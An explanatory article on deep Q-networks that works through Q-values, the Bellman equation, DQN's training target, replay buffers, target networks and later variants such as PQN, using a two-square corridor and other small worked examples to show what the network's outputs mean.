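# Deep Q-networks: the training target, greedy action selection and what the outputs mean

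## What a deep Q-network is and how it is used to act

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes in a description of a situation and outputs one number for each available action. Training adjusts the network so that each number estimates the future reward that follows the action. The system then takes the action with the largest number. Researchers at DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company in London, introduced the method in 2013 to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of from examples of correct behaviour.

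Anyone can print the number a DQN gives each action, so its choices look easy to explain. For example, one might say the agent went right because "right" had the higher number. How much that explains depends on what the numbers estimate, which can be defined with a very small task.

### A corridor with two squares

In reinforcement learning, the *agent* is whatever makes the choices, here a computer program. At each step the agent is in a *state*, meaning the situation as the program receives it. It takes an *action*, gets a *reward* (a single number) and arrives in the next state. Everything outside the agent, including the rule for giving rewards, is the *environment*. In the Atari work, the reward is the change in the game's score.

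An agent moves between two squares in a row, "far" on the left and "near" on the right, with an exit to the right of "near". In either square the agent can move left or right. Leaving through the exit gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task. Every other move gives a reward of 0. If the agent moves left from "far", it hits a wall and stays where it is.

A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. "Always move right" is a policy for the corridor, and so is "toss a coin in every square". To compare policies one needs a score for a whole run, and the standard score is the *return*: the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a *discount factor*, γ, once per step of delay. If r₁ is the reward for the action the agent takes now, r₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on, then

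return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In the corridor γ is 0.9, so an agent that moves right from "near" has a return of 10, and an agent that walks straight out from "far" has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. It also makes the return higher when the agent leaves sooner. With γ = 1, a run that bumped into the wall fifty times before leaving would have a return of 10, the same as a run that left at once.

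DeepMind's Atari agents used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and chose an action fifteen times per second of play. A point that arrived a hundred actions later, after less than seven seconds, therefore counted for only about 37% of an immediate point.

### Q-values and the Bellman optimality equation

The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return of taking that action there and then following some stated policy. "Expected" means averaged over whatever is random, in the environment or in the policy itself. The last part of the definition is easy to overlook. An action has no Q-value on its own, only a Q-value under a policy for the steps that come after it, and in the corridor the choice of policy changes the numbers a great deal:

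| First action | Then always left | Then a coin toss each step | Then the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "far", left | 0 | 5.83 | 8.1 |
| "far", right | 0 | 7.12 | 9 |
| "near", left | 0 | 5.83 | 8.1 |
| "near", right | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Moving right from "far" has a value of 0 if the agent then goes left forever, and 9 if it continues right through the exit. Moving right from "near" is the only move with the same value in every column, because it ends the episode and leaves no later actions for the policy to choose.

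The last column is the *optimal Q-function*, Q*, which gives the Q-values when the agent acts optimally after the first action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), the first DQN paper, defines it equivalently as the highest expected return any policy can achieve after a given state and action.

Q* obeys an identity, the *Bellman optimality equation*, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words: the optimal value of an action is the reward it brings at once, plus γ times the value of the best action in the state it leads to, averaged over the states it might lead to. In symbols:

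Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s and a are the current state and action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ runs over the actions available in s′. E is the average over chance. When an action ends the episode, there is no next state and the second term is zero.

Although Q* appears on both sides of the equation, one can solve it by hand for the corridor. Moving right from "near" ends the episode and gives 10. No run can return more than 10, so right is the best action in "near", and moving right from "far" is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Moving left from "far" leaves the agent in "far", so its value is 0.9 times the best value in "far". If left were the best action there, its value would equal 0.9 times itself and so would have to be zero, which is less than 9. The best value in "far" is therefore 9, and moving left is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Moving left from "near" also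 puts the agent in "far", so it is worth 8.1 too. Both 8.1 values assume that the agent then goes straight to the exit.

An agent that has the four Q* values can act perfectly without a map of the corridor. It looks up the two values for its square and takes the action with the larger one. Each value already accounts for future rewards, so this simple rule can select actions that lead to reward many steps later. The values are hard to obtain when the agent hasn't been told how the environment works.

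### From Watkins's table to Atari

The psychologist's version of that difficulty, how an animal learns from delayed rewards, led to the first practical answer. In his recollections on the page *Turing Award 2025*, Chris Watkins describes reading, in 1987, a 1983 paper by Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Chuck Anderson on learning to balance a pole. He looked for a theory to explain why their algorithm worked and found it in a 1962 textbook by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus on dynamic programming, a set of methods for calculating optimal policies. Those methods required complete knowledge of the task beforehand, so Watkins asked what an agent could learn by experiencing the task one state at a time.

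The simplest of Watkins's answers was Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After every step, it moves the entry for the action it just took slightly towards the reward plus γ times the highest entry for the next state. This target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with the table's current guesses in place of Q*. Watkins submitted his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, in May 1989. According to his page *PhD Thesis*, it contained a sketch of a proof that the method converges. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, pointed out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, and in 1992 they published a proof that did. The result holds for a table, and only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

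The corridor needs a table of only four entries. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels in up to 128 colours, so a table with a row for every possible screen would be too large to store, and most of its rows would never be filled in. A neural network avoids this problem because what it learns from one screen carries over to similar ones. Gerald Tesauro's earlier program TD-Gammon had used a small network to learn backgammon to a superhuman standard, but similar attempts at chess, Go and checkers had been less successful. Theoretical work had also shown that Q-learning with a network could diverge, meaning that its estimates could grow without limit instead of settling. Mnih and colleagues recount that many in the field had concluded that backgammon was a special case.

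"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2013) reported results for a deep Q-network on seven Atari games, using the same architecture and learning algorithm for each. The agent outperformed all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three (Breakout, Enduro and Pong). It averaged 168 points on Breakout, where the expert scored 31, but 1,705 on Seaquest, where the expert scored 28,010.

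*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), published in *Nature* two years later, made the method famous. It extended the work to 49 games, with a larger network and 50 million frames of training per game, or about 38 days of play. It also added a second, older copy of the network to compute the training targets. The agent beat the best existing reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the games, and on 29 it reached more than 75% of the score of a professional games tester. "Human-level" in the title refers to this scale, on which random play scores 0% and the tester, after about two hours of practice on each game, scores 100%.

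Results varied widely around this average. In Breakout the agent found the best known strategy, which is to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall so that the ball bounces behind it and clears bricks from above. In *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's summary for a general audience, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) call such strategies surprisingly far-sighted. Of the 49 games, the agent did worst at Montezuma's Revenge, which requires much longer plans.

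In 2025 and 2026, value-based methods, which learn Q-values and act on them, are suited mainly to problems where an agent chooses from a short list of options. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of methods for mobile radio networks, describes them as a natural fit for decisions such as scheduling or choosing a configuration, but does not show that operators use them. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) presents them as one of two main families of algorithms for that field, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the control of drones and software-defined networks as a research example. *TQL* (2026) investigates why transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have scaled badly as value networks, and proposes a remedy.

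### What goes into the network and what comes out

A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the DQN takes the last four frames as input. The program converts each frame to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 × 84 pixels. The resulting 28,224 numbers are the state. They cover only a fraction of a second of play, so the input is missing anything that left the screen earlier, even if it still matters to the game.

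In the 2015 version, the stack passes through three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters. These small filters slide across the image and respond to local patterns such as edges or moving shapes. A layer of 512 units then combines the filters' outputs from across the screen, and the output layer has one unit for each action the game allows, between 4 and 18 depending on the game. With these layer sizes, the network has about 1.7 million adjustable weights.

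Some earlier designs took the state and one action as input and produced a single Q-value, so a program had to run the network once for each action it compared. A DQN has one output per action, so a single run gives all the Q-values for a state. Its designers set the number of outputs to match the number of actions, but gave the network no information about which joystick movement each action stood for. When a chart of a DQN's outputs has labels such as "up" and "fire", a person has added them from the game's list of controls.

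The output layer is linear, so its values are not limited to a fixed range. They can be negative or large, and they need not sum to any particular total. Mnih and colleagues show a moment from Pong in which the ball is heading toward the agent's paddle and every action has a value of about 0.7. Slightly later, when the ball is closer, the value of "up" is still high, but the value of "down" has dropped to −0.9 because moving down would now lose the point.

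Every fourth frame, the program runs the network on the current stack of frames, finds the largest output, and repeats the corresponding action until the next choice. On a small share of steps it chooses an action at random instead, so that it keeps exploring. The policy is derived from the Q-values rather than from a separate network, so any change in the weights that alters which output is largest also changes what the agent does.

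*SPOTting the Future* (2026) lists policy-based methods alongside value-based ones. In a policy-based method, the network outputs a probability for each action, and the probabilities sum to one. An output of 0.9 for "right" means the agent will go right nine times in ten. A Q-network's output of 9 for "right" is instead an estimate of reward, and whether the agent goes right depends on the outputs for the other actions as well.

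A Q-network for the corridor would take the square as input and output two numbers. After perfect training, they would be 8.1 and 9 in "far" and 8.1 and 10 in "near", and the agent would leave in two steps. But training starts from random weights, and an untrained network also outputs two numbers for each square, which have nothing to do with reward. Any meaning the outputs have comes from the target that training moves them towards.

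## How the training target is built

The target for an output is the reward the agent received plus γ times the highest Q-value that a network estimates for the next state. Unlike an image classifier, which is trained on correct labels, a Q-network is never given the correct Q-values. Only the reward in the target comes from the environment, and the rest is an estimate. Building a target partly from the network's own estimates is called *bootstrapping*, and it lets a program learn from a single step of play without waiting for the episode to end.

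### One update, step by step

While the agent plays, the program records each step as a *transition*: the state s, the action a, the reward r, the next state s′, and whether the episode ended. Each transition goes into the *replay buffer*, a store that holds the most recent million and overwrites the oldest. The program also keeps two copies of the network. It trains the copy with weights θ. The other copy, the *target network*, has older weights θ⁻ and serves only to compute targets. An update then has four steps:

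1. Draw a transition at random from the replay buffer. (The Atari agents draw 32 at a time and average the results.)
2. Run the target network on s′ and compute the target, y = r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻). If the episode ended with this transition, y = r.
3. Run the trained network on s and read the output for a, the action the agent took.
4. Change θ slightly so that the loss, (y − Q(s, a; θ))², gets smaller, treating y as a fixed number.

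In symbols, the last step is

θ ← θ + α · (y − Q(s, a; θ)) · ∇Q(s, a; θ)

where α is a small step size and ∇Q is the gradient, a list of how strongly each weight affects the output for a. After every 10,000 updates, according to Tan and Brunskill (2018), in *CNNs and Deep Q Learning*, the program copies θ into θ⁻. The target network then stays as it is for the next 10,000. In their 2013 paper, Mnih and colleagues had already written the loss with earlier weights in the target, but their algorithm used the current weights there until the 2015 version.

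The target uses the maximum of imperfect estimates, which tends to make it too high. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, reduce this bias by choosing the next action with one network and estimating its value with the other.

Only transitions that end an episode have a target that contains no estimate. In the corridor, moving right from "near" has a target of 10 however wrong the network is. Every other target is a reward of 0 plus an estimate, so all the other correct values depend on this one.

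The designers decide when an episode ends and how to count rewards. Tan and Brunskill report that in games with several lives, the Atari agents' training treated the loss of a life as the end of an episode, even though the game continued. The target for a fatal move therefore left out any points scored in the next life. During training, the program also replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, which let Mnih and colleagues use one step size for all games. They note that the agent then can't tell a large reward from a small one. With this clipping, the reward for leaving the corridor would be 1 instead of 10, and the optimal values would be 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

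Only the output for the action taken receives an error. If the agent moved right, the transition contains no evidence about the result of moving left. In Watkins's table, the entry for left would stay unchanged, but a network's output for left usually changes too because the outputs share weights.

This happens even in a network with a single hidden unit. Suppose the unit has a value of 1 in "near", and the network multiplies it by 2 to get the output for left and by 1 to get the output for right, so the outputs are 2 and 1. The agent moves right and leaves, so the target for right is 10 and the error is 9. With a step size of 0.01, the update raises both the multiplier for right and the value of the hidden unit from 1 to 1.09. The output for right becomes 1.09 × 1.09, or about 1.19. The output for left becomes 2 × 1.09 = 2.18, a rise of 0.18, which is almost as much as the rise for right,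 even though the agent didn't move left.

In the 2015 Atari network, each action has its own 513 weights in the output layer. The actions share all the other weights, which make up more than 99% of the total. So when the agent has rarely tried an action in a certain kind of situation, the output for that action depends heavily on updates for other actions and other screens.

### How reward spreads back through the corridor

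The four entries for the corridor can all start at zero. In each sweep, every entry takes on the value of its target, computed from the entries of the sweep before:

| | "far", left | "far", right | "near", left | "near", right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Sweep 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Sweep 3 | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 | 10 |
| Sweep 4 | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 | 10 |

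In sweep 1, only moving right from "near" brings a reward, so the other three targets are 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. In sweep 2, the best entry in "near" is 10, so the target for moving right from "far" is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Both left moves put the agent in "far", where the best entry was still 0 after sweep 1, so their targets stay at 0 until sweep 3, when they become 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The four numbers don't change after that, and they are the Q* values.

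Reward therefore spreads backwards by one step per sweep. In a corridor of a hundred squares, the entry for moving right in the square farthest from the reward would stay at zero for 99 sweeps. The agent can choose the best actions before the entries are accurate. After sweep 2, the entry for moving right is the larger one in both squares, although both entries for moving left are still too low by 8.1.

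Instead of making such sweeps, a DQN moves its outputs a little at a time towards the targets of randomly drawn transitions. Because the target network stays fixed between copies, each copy would carry a reward back by at most one step in a table. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of comparable Atari agents at 12.5 million updates, which allows for 1,250 copies. These could carry a reward back by at most 1,250 decisions, or about 83 seconds of play. With γ = 0.99, a reward that far away counts for less than a hundred-thousandth of its size, so discounting is a tighter limit than the number of copies. A network can also carry rewards back faster than a table, because a value learned on one screen carries over to similar screens at once.

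### Why the table version converges

The zeros at the start were not a lucky choice. One sweep is an operation that turns a table Q into a new table, TQ, whose entries are the targets:

(TQ)(s, a) = E[ r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

T is the *Bellman operator*. Q* is the table that it leaves unchanged, which is what the Bellman optimality equation states. T also brings any two tables closer together:

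max |TQ₁ − TQ₂| ≤ γ · max |Q₁ − Q₂|

where each max is the largest difference over all states and actions. To see why, suppose that no entry of Q₁ differs from the same entry of Q₂ by more than d. Then the best entries in any state differ by at most d as well. The rewards are the same for both tables and cancel, averaging over next states can't make the largest difference larger, and multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γd. An operation with this property, for a γ below 1, is a *contraction*. If Q₂ is Q*, the inequality means that every sweep cuts the largest error to at most γ times what it was.

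In the corridor, the largest error falls from 10 to 9, then to 8.1, then to 0. The first two sweeps each multiply it by 0.9, the largest factor the inequality allows. If all four entries start at 100, the table still reaches Q*, but takes 24 sweeps instead of 3. The entry for moving right from "near" drops to 10 immediately. The other three are still at about 35 after ten sweeps, because an agent that keeps moving left never reaches the exit, so only the discount factor reduces the inflated estimates.

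Watkins's agent can't compute the average in the formula for T, because it sees only one next state at a time. Instead, it moves an entry part of the way towards a target that may be too high or too low by chance. These errors average out if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Gallici and colleagues give the two standard conditions. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that an entry can recover from any bad starting value, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the random scatter dies away. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both.

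The argument doesn't fully hold for a network, because a network can't set each output separately to its target. Each round of training therefore combines T with a fit across all the states. Brunskill (2020) warns in *CNNs and Deep Q Learning* that this fit can be an expansion, which makes errors larger and can undo the shrinking that T provides.

### Why no gradient passes through the target

The target also depends on a network's weights. If the same weights are used to calculate both the target and Q(s, a), as in the 2013 algorithm, changing them can reduce the squared error by moving either value towards the other. DQN treats the target as a constant when it calculates the gradient, so the gradient includes only the weights' effect on Q(s, a). Programmers call this stopping the gradient at the target.

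If the gradient also passed through the target, an update could make a correct value worse. In the corridor after sweep 1, the entry for moving right from "far" is 0, and the entry for moving right from "near" is 10, which is correct. A transition from "far" to "near" has a target of 9 and so an error of 9. With a step size of 0.1, the usual update raises the "far" entry to 0.9. Passing the gradient through the target would also lower the "near" entry by 0.81, to 9.19, even though the error arises only because the "far" entry is still too low.

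Stopping the gradient removes a guarantee of ordinary supervised training, where each sufficiently small step reduces one fixed loss. Gallici and colleagues point out that DQN-type updates are not the gradient of any objective. The loss in step 4 is an ordinary loss while the target network stays fixed, but it changes at the next copy. A small loss therefore means that the outputs agree with targets from the older network, which may themselves be far from Q*.

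In 1995 Leemon Baird proposed the *residual gradient* method, which lets the gradient pass through the target. Its objective is the square of the *Bellman error*, the difference between an output and the expected value of its target. This objective doesn't change during training, so small gradient descent steps keep reducing it. The method runs into trouble when the next state is partly random.

Suppose an action brings no reward and leads with equal probability to a state whose best value is 10 or to one whose best value is 0. With γ = 0.9, the target is 9 half the time and 0 the other half. The correct Q-value is the average, 4.5, and at 4.5 the Bellman error is zero. But each single transition still shows an error of 4.5 in one direction or the other, and its square is 20.25. In general,

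average of (y − Q)² = (average of y − Q)² + variance of y

where Q stands for Q(s, a). With a stopped gradient the variance does no harm, because y counts as fixed and changing Q(s, a) can't affect how much y varies. The residual gradient method does change y. If it estimates the gradient from single transitions, it also reduces the variance, by lowering the value of the good next state and raising the value of the bad one. Both were correct before.

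The remedy is to draw two next states independently for the same state and action. The program takes the error from one draw and the gradient from the other. Because the draws are independent, the average of their product is the gradient used in Baird's method. A simulator that can return to an earlier state can supply both draws, but an agent that is simply playing leaves the state after the first.

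This objection is weaker for Atari games, which van Hasselt and colleagues describe as deterministic. A second draw from the same game position would be identical to the first. But the four frames that a DQN receives don't always identify the position, so the same input can be followed by different screens.

### What the replay buffer and target network contribute

A replay buffer lets the program train on random draws from a long stretch of play. If it instead trained on each transition as it occurred and then discarded it, it would train on almost the same example many times in a row, because successive Atari frames are nearly identical. Mnih and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If the largest output is for moving left, the agent goes left and the new training examples come mostly from the left of the screen. If a few updates then make the output for moving right the largest, the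 new examples come mostly from the right. Random draws mix examples from these phases. They also let the program use a transition more than once. The 2013 algorithm draws 32 transitions after every step, so an average transition is used in 32 updates before the program overwrites it.

Old transitions remain usable because the target takes the maximum Q-value over next actions, so it doesn't depend on what the agent did next. They would not remain usable in SARSA, a related method whose target uses the agent's actual next action.

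The target network deals with a side effect of sharing weights. An update that raises the output for "right" in "far" will probably raise the outputs in "near" too, since the two inputs have features in common. If the program computed targets with the same weights, the target for "far" would also rise, and the next update would move the output toward a higher number. Computing targets with an older copy of the weights keeps the target fixed while the output approaches it.

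DeepMind measured the effect of the two components by removing them. Slides from ICLR (2015), a machine learning conference, give the scores for five games. Course notes from Duke University (2025) credit the same figures to David Silver, who co-wrote both DQN papers.

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay buffer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
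| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

On four of the five games, the replay buffer contributes more than the target network. Removing the buffer lowers the full system's score by 97% on Breakout and by 61% to 86% on the other games. Removing the target network lowers it by 17% to 24% on Breakout, Enduro and Space Invaders, 45% on River Raid and 72% on Seaquest. Seaquest is the exception, where the target network alone does better than the buffer alone, and five games are too few to explain why. The system also clipped its rewards, which according to the slides from ICLR keeps Q-values from becoming too large. Its network had no normalisation layers, which hold the activity inside a network to a standard range. The later methods described below rely on such layers when they remove one or both components,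 so the 2015 scores don't show how the removal affects those methods.

### Training without a target network

The target network's outdated weights slow learning, and a replay buffer of a million transitions takes up a lot of memory. Gallici and colleagues removed both in a method called PQN (parallelised Q-network), which makes three other changes to compensate.

PQN plays many copies of the game at once on a graphics processor. Transitions from different copies are less alike than successive frames of one game, so a batch of new transitions has much of the variety that random draws from a buffer would provide. PQN trains on a short stretch of recent play and then discards it.

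The network also applies *LayerNorm*, which rescales a layer's activity for each input to a standard mean and spread. This limits the size of the signal that reaches the output layer, regardless of which states the training examples come from. Gallici and colleagues prove that this kind of training converges without a target network if it uses LayerNorm, a sufficiently wide layer and a mild penalty on large weights, and some regularity conditions hold. In their test on Baird's counterexample, a small task designed to make such training diverge, training converged, and most of the effect came from LayerNorm rather than the penalty.

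The last change is to the target, which is now a *λ-return*. The program works backwards through the recent steps and computes

Rₜ = rₜ + γ · [ λRₜ₊₁ + (1 − λ) · maxₐ′ Q(sₜ₊₁, a′) ]

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the target relies on what happened next rather than on the network's estimate. With λ = 0 this is the ordinary target. Suppose all outputs for the corridor are zero and the agent walks from "far" through "near" to the exit. The target for "near" is 10. With λ = 0.65, the target for "far" is 0.9 × (0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 0) = 5.85, where the ordinary target would be 0. The reward has reached "far" in one pass. In a comparison on ten Atari games, 0.65 was the best value of λ by a clear margin, and 0 was much worse.

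On those ten games, PQN scored higher than PPO, a widely used policy-based method, and trained in 1 hour instead of 2.5. It also beat two improved versions of DQN after the same number of frames, using 780,000 updates where they used 12.5 million. On the full set of 57 games, it reached the median score of Rainbow, a system that combines several extensions of DQN. It needed somewhat more play than Rainbow but trained about 50 times faster. It matched or passed human scores on 40 of the 57 games. Most of its failures were in games where rewards are hard to find, and Gallici and colleagues attribute these failures to PQN's simple random exploration. Each Atari result is an average of only three training runs.

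Gallici and colleagues also put a buffer of one million transitions back into PQN. The final score stayed the same, but training took about six times as long. This is consistent with the 2015 figures, where the system without a buffer had only the latest frames of a single game to learn from. The buffer is therefore one of several ways to get varied examples. PQN's speed advantage depends on a simulator that can run many copies of the environment at once, which a physical robot doesn't have.

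PQN still stops the gradient at the target. It computes the targets for a batch of recent play before training on that batch, so they stay fixed for a few updates, though not for thousands. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), which compares designs for the image-processing layers of such agents, presents stable training as what makes it possible to remove the target network, not as a result of removing it.

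CrossQ (2024) drops the target network but keeps the replay buffer. It relies on BatchNorm, which rescales activity using averages over a batch of examples instead of within one example. Gallici and colleagues found that CrossQ needs several other modifications to work, and that adding these to PQN made the Atari results worse. Applying BatchNorm to the inputs did help in Craftax, an open-ended survival game. A version of PQN with memory reached 16% of the maximum score in that game, compared with 15.3% for PPO.

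The convergence proof for PQN gives a weaker guarantee than the contraction argument gives for a table of Q-values. It shows that training settles at a point where the average update is zero, but Gallici and colleagues note that the outputs there can still differ from the true Q-values.

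## What each output number means

The output for an action estimates the return from taking that action once and then acting greedily, which means always taking the action with the highest output. This follows from the training target, which combines the reward for the action the agent took with the maximum over the outputs for the next state. Using the maximum corresponds to making the best available choice at every later step.

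In the corridor, the correct output for moving left from "far" is 8.1, only 0.9 below the value of moving right, because a single mistake delays the reward by just one step. The output does not measure the value of always moving left there, which is 0.

A trained agent in "far" moves right, so the 9 is a forecast of its own return. The 8.1 is the forecast for a detour it would make only by accident, for example on a random exploratory step. In an Atari game with 18 actions, one output is the forecast for the agent's own play, while each of the other 17 is the forecast for departing from that play for a single action.

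### Eating cake once and eating it forever

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with an agent that can eat cake or abstain while it is in a good state. Abstaining brings no reward and keeps the agent in the good state. Eating brings a reward of 1, but half the time it moves the agent to a bad state that it can never leave. The bad state has a value of −2(1 + ε)/γ whatever the agent does there, where ε is a small positive number unrelated to exploration.

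If V is the value of the good state under the policy the agent follows later, then

value of eating = 1 + γ · [ ½V + ½ · (−2(1 + ε)/γ) ] = ½γV − ε

The pleasure of the cake and the risk of the bad state almost cancel, which leaves a small loss of ε. The best policy is to abstain forever, so the optimal V is 0 and the Q* of eating is −ε. For an agent that always eats, V is itself the value of eating. The equation becomes V = ½γV − ε, and its solution is

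V = −ε / (1 − γ/2)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, eating once lowers the return by 0.1, and eating at every opportunity lowers it by about 0.18. Bellemare and colleagues describe the Q* of eating as the value of a *nonstationary* policy, which eats on the first visit to the state and abstains on every later visit. No policy that always takes the same action in a given state has a return of −ε.

The distinction is harmless when the values are exact, because the agent never takes the worse action. When they contain errors, a greedy agent can repeat a mistake each time it returns to the state, but the Q-value accounts for making it only once. Suppose a network for the corridor is correct everywhere except that its output for moving left from "far" is 9.1 instead of 8.1. The agent will keep moving left until training corrects that output, and if it is never corrected, the agent's return will be 0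 instead of 9.

Bellemare and colleagues propose a different target, the *consistent Bellman operator*, which includes some of this repetition in the value of a worse action. If an action leaves the agent in the same state, the target uses the value of that action again instead of the maximum over actions. The value of eating cake becomes −ε/(1 − γ/2). In the corridor, moving left from "far" becomes worth 0, since its value must equal 0.9 times itself. Moving left from "near" is still worth 8.1, because the agent lands in a different square and the target takes the maximum there. The best actions stay the best, but the outputs for other actions may no longer be the return from taking the action once and then acting optimally.

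### Outputs in the middle of training

Acting greedily on a Q-function gives a policy with its own true Q-values. Bellemare and colleagues remark that these match the original Q-function only if it is Q*. If they match, each Q-value is the true value of taking one action and then following the greedy policy, so it equals the expected reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. This is the Bellman optimality equation, which only Q* satisfies.

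So before training reaches Q*, at least one output is wrong as a value for the agent's current greedy policy. After sweep 2 in the corridor, the greedy policy was already to move right in both squares, but the entries for moving left were 0 instead of 8.1. The four entries are the exact values of another policy, which moves left in "far" and right in "near". The agent isn't following that policy, and moving right has the higher value in its table for "far".

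If the table starts at zero, each entry after k sweeps is the best return the agent can collect within k steps. Moving left from "far" had a value of 0 after two sweeps because an agent that moves left first can't reach the exit by its second step.

With other starting values, the agent's imagined run of k steps ends with a reward equal to the starting estimate, discounted by γᵏ. The corridor entries that had fallen from 100 to about 35 after ten sweeps were 100 × 0.9¹⁰, the value of wandering for ten steps and then receiving a reward of 100 that doesn't exist in the task.

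In *Inverse Policy Evaluation for Value-based Sequential Decision-making*, Chan, De Asis and Sutton (2020) plot this kind of failure for a task with two states. They calculate the true values of both states under every possible policy, and these values form a region on the plot. During a 500-step run of Q-learning, the estimates repeatedly leave the region, which means they match the true values of no policy. This happens more when the agent keeps a small fixed rate of random actions, and Chan and colleagues suggest sudden changes in the training data as a possible cause. Each plot shows one representative run, so it demonstrates that the problem occurs but not how often.

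A DQN's targets come from an older copy of the network, and its weights are shared between states, so counting sweeps gives only a loose guide to what its outputs mean. A network of limited size also can't be expected to represent Q* exactly for a game with millions of possible screens. Training aims to make each output the value of taking an action once and then acting greedily, but some outputs will still be wrong after training ends, and the size of these errors has to be measured.

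### SARSA and the edge of a cliff

While it trains, a DQN doesn't act greedily all the time. In the 2013 experiments, Mnih and colleagues lowered the share of random actions from 100% to 10% over the first million frames and then kept it there. The target's maximum ignores these random actions, whereas SARSA's target includes them:

y = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the agent actually takes in s′, whether greedy or random. SARSA's values therefore estimate the return from taking an action once and then following the agent's own behavior, including its exploration.

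In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) compare the two methods on a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move brings a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff brings −100 and puts the agent back at the start. There is no discounting, and 10% of the agent's actions are random.

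Q-learning finds the shortest route, which runs along the row just above the cliff. It takes 13 moves, so the Q* value of its first move is −13. SARSA learns a route through the upper part of the grid, away from the cliff. A route along the top row takes 17 moves.

With random actions, the edge route becomes worse than the top row. A random action is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, so on each step the agent has a 2.5% chance of moving randomly in a given direction. From 11 squares on the edge route, counting the start, one such move leads into the cliff, so about one attempt in four ends in a fall. The rules imply an average return of about −50 for an agent that follows the edge route while exploring, and about −22 for one that follows the top row. Sutton and Barto likewise report that Q-learning collects less reward than SARSA during training.

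Q-learning's −13 is a correct estimate of the return if the agent stopped exploring, but it is far too high as a forecast of the exploring agent's next episode. SARSA's values forecast that episode better, but they would be too low for the edge route if the agent made no random moves. Sutton and Barto note that both methods converge to the optimal policy if the share of random actions shrinks gradually to zero.

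Q-learning puts a high value on a step along the edge because its target assumes the agent makes no missteps afterwards. That value alone is no evidence that the network has missed the cliff. The network may have learned the −100 for stepping off very accurately and still give the step along the edge a value close to −13.

### The units of a Q-value

A Q-value is an amount of discounted reward, in whatever units the training program used for rewards. In a DQN for Atari, Q-values are neither points nor probabilities of winning. In Pong, for instance, an output of about 0.7 can arise in several ways. With γ = 0.99, a point certain to arrive 36 decisions later (about 2.4 seconds) has a value of about 0.7. So does a 70% chance of a point now. A longer run of points won and lost can also add up to 0.7.

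Discounting and reward clipping together limit the size of true Q-values. If each decision's reward is between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the largest possible return is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which adds up to 100. True Q-values therefore lie between −100 and 100, even in a game where people score tens of thousands of points.

Clipping can change which behaviour is best, as well as the scale. Suppose a player has time to hit either ten small targets worth 10 points each or one large target worth 200. The large target gives the better score. After clipping, each target is worth 1, so the small ones are worth 10 in total and a perfectly trained network has a higher output for going after them. Its outputs are correct for a game that counts scoring events instead of points.

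Some agents instead divide every reward by the size of the first non-zero reward they receive, according to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), a review of how researchers use Atari games as tests. In the corridor, this would divide every reward by 10. Dividing all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of the actions, and multiplying the outputs by that number restores the original units.

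A nonlinear rescaling of returns can change which action ranks highest. If a network learns the average square root of the return, it values a certain return of 25 at 5. A coin toss between 0 and 64 has an average return of 32 but a value of only 4, so the network ranks the certain 25 higher. Squaring the outputs doesn't recover the average returns.

Machado and colleagues also point out that researchers judge Atari agents by their undiscounted score but usually train them to maximise a discounted one. Agents trained this way tend to do better, even on the undiscounted measure, but their outputs are not predictions of the final score.

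### Where the counting stops

The return includes only rewards up to the end of the episode, so an output's meaning depends on what counted as the end during training. Under the 2015 rule, losing a life ended a training episode, so the correct outputs just before an unavoidable death are close to zero even if the player has four lives left. Test episodes, however, ran for the whole game.

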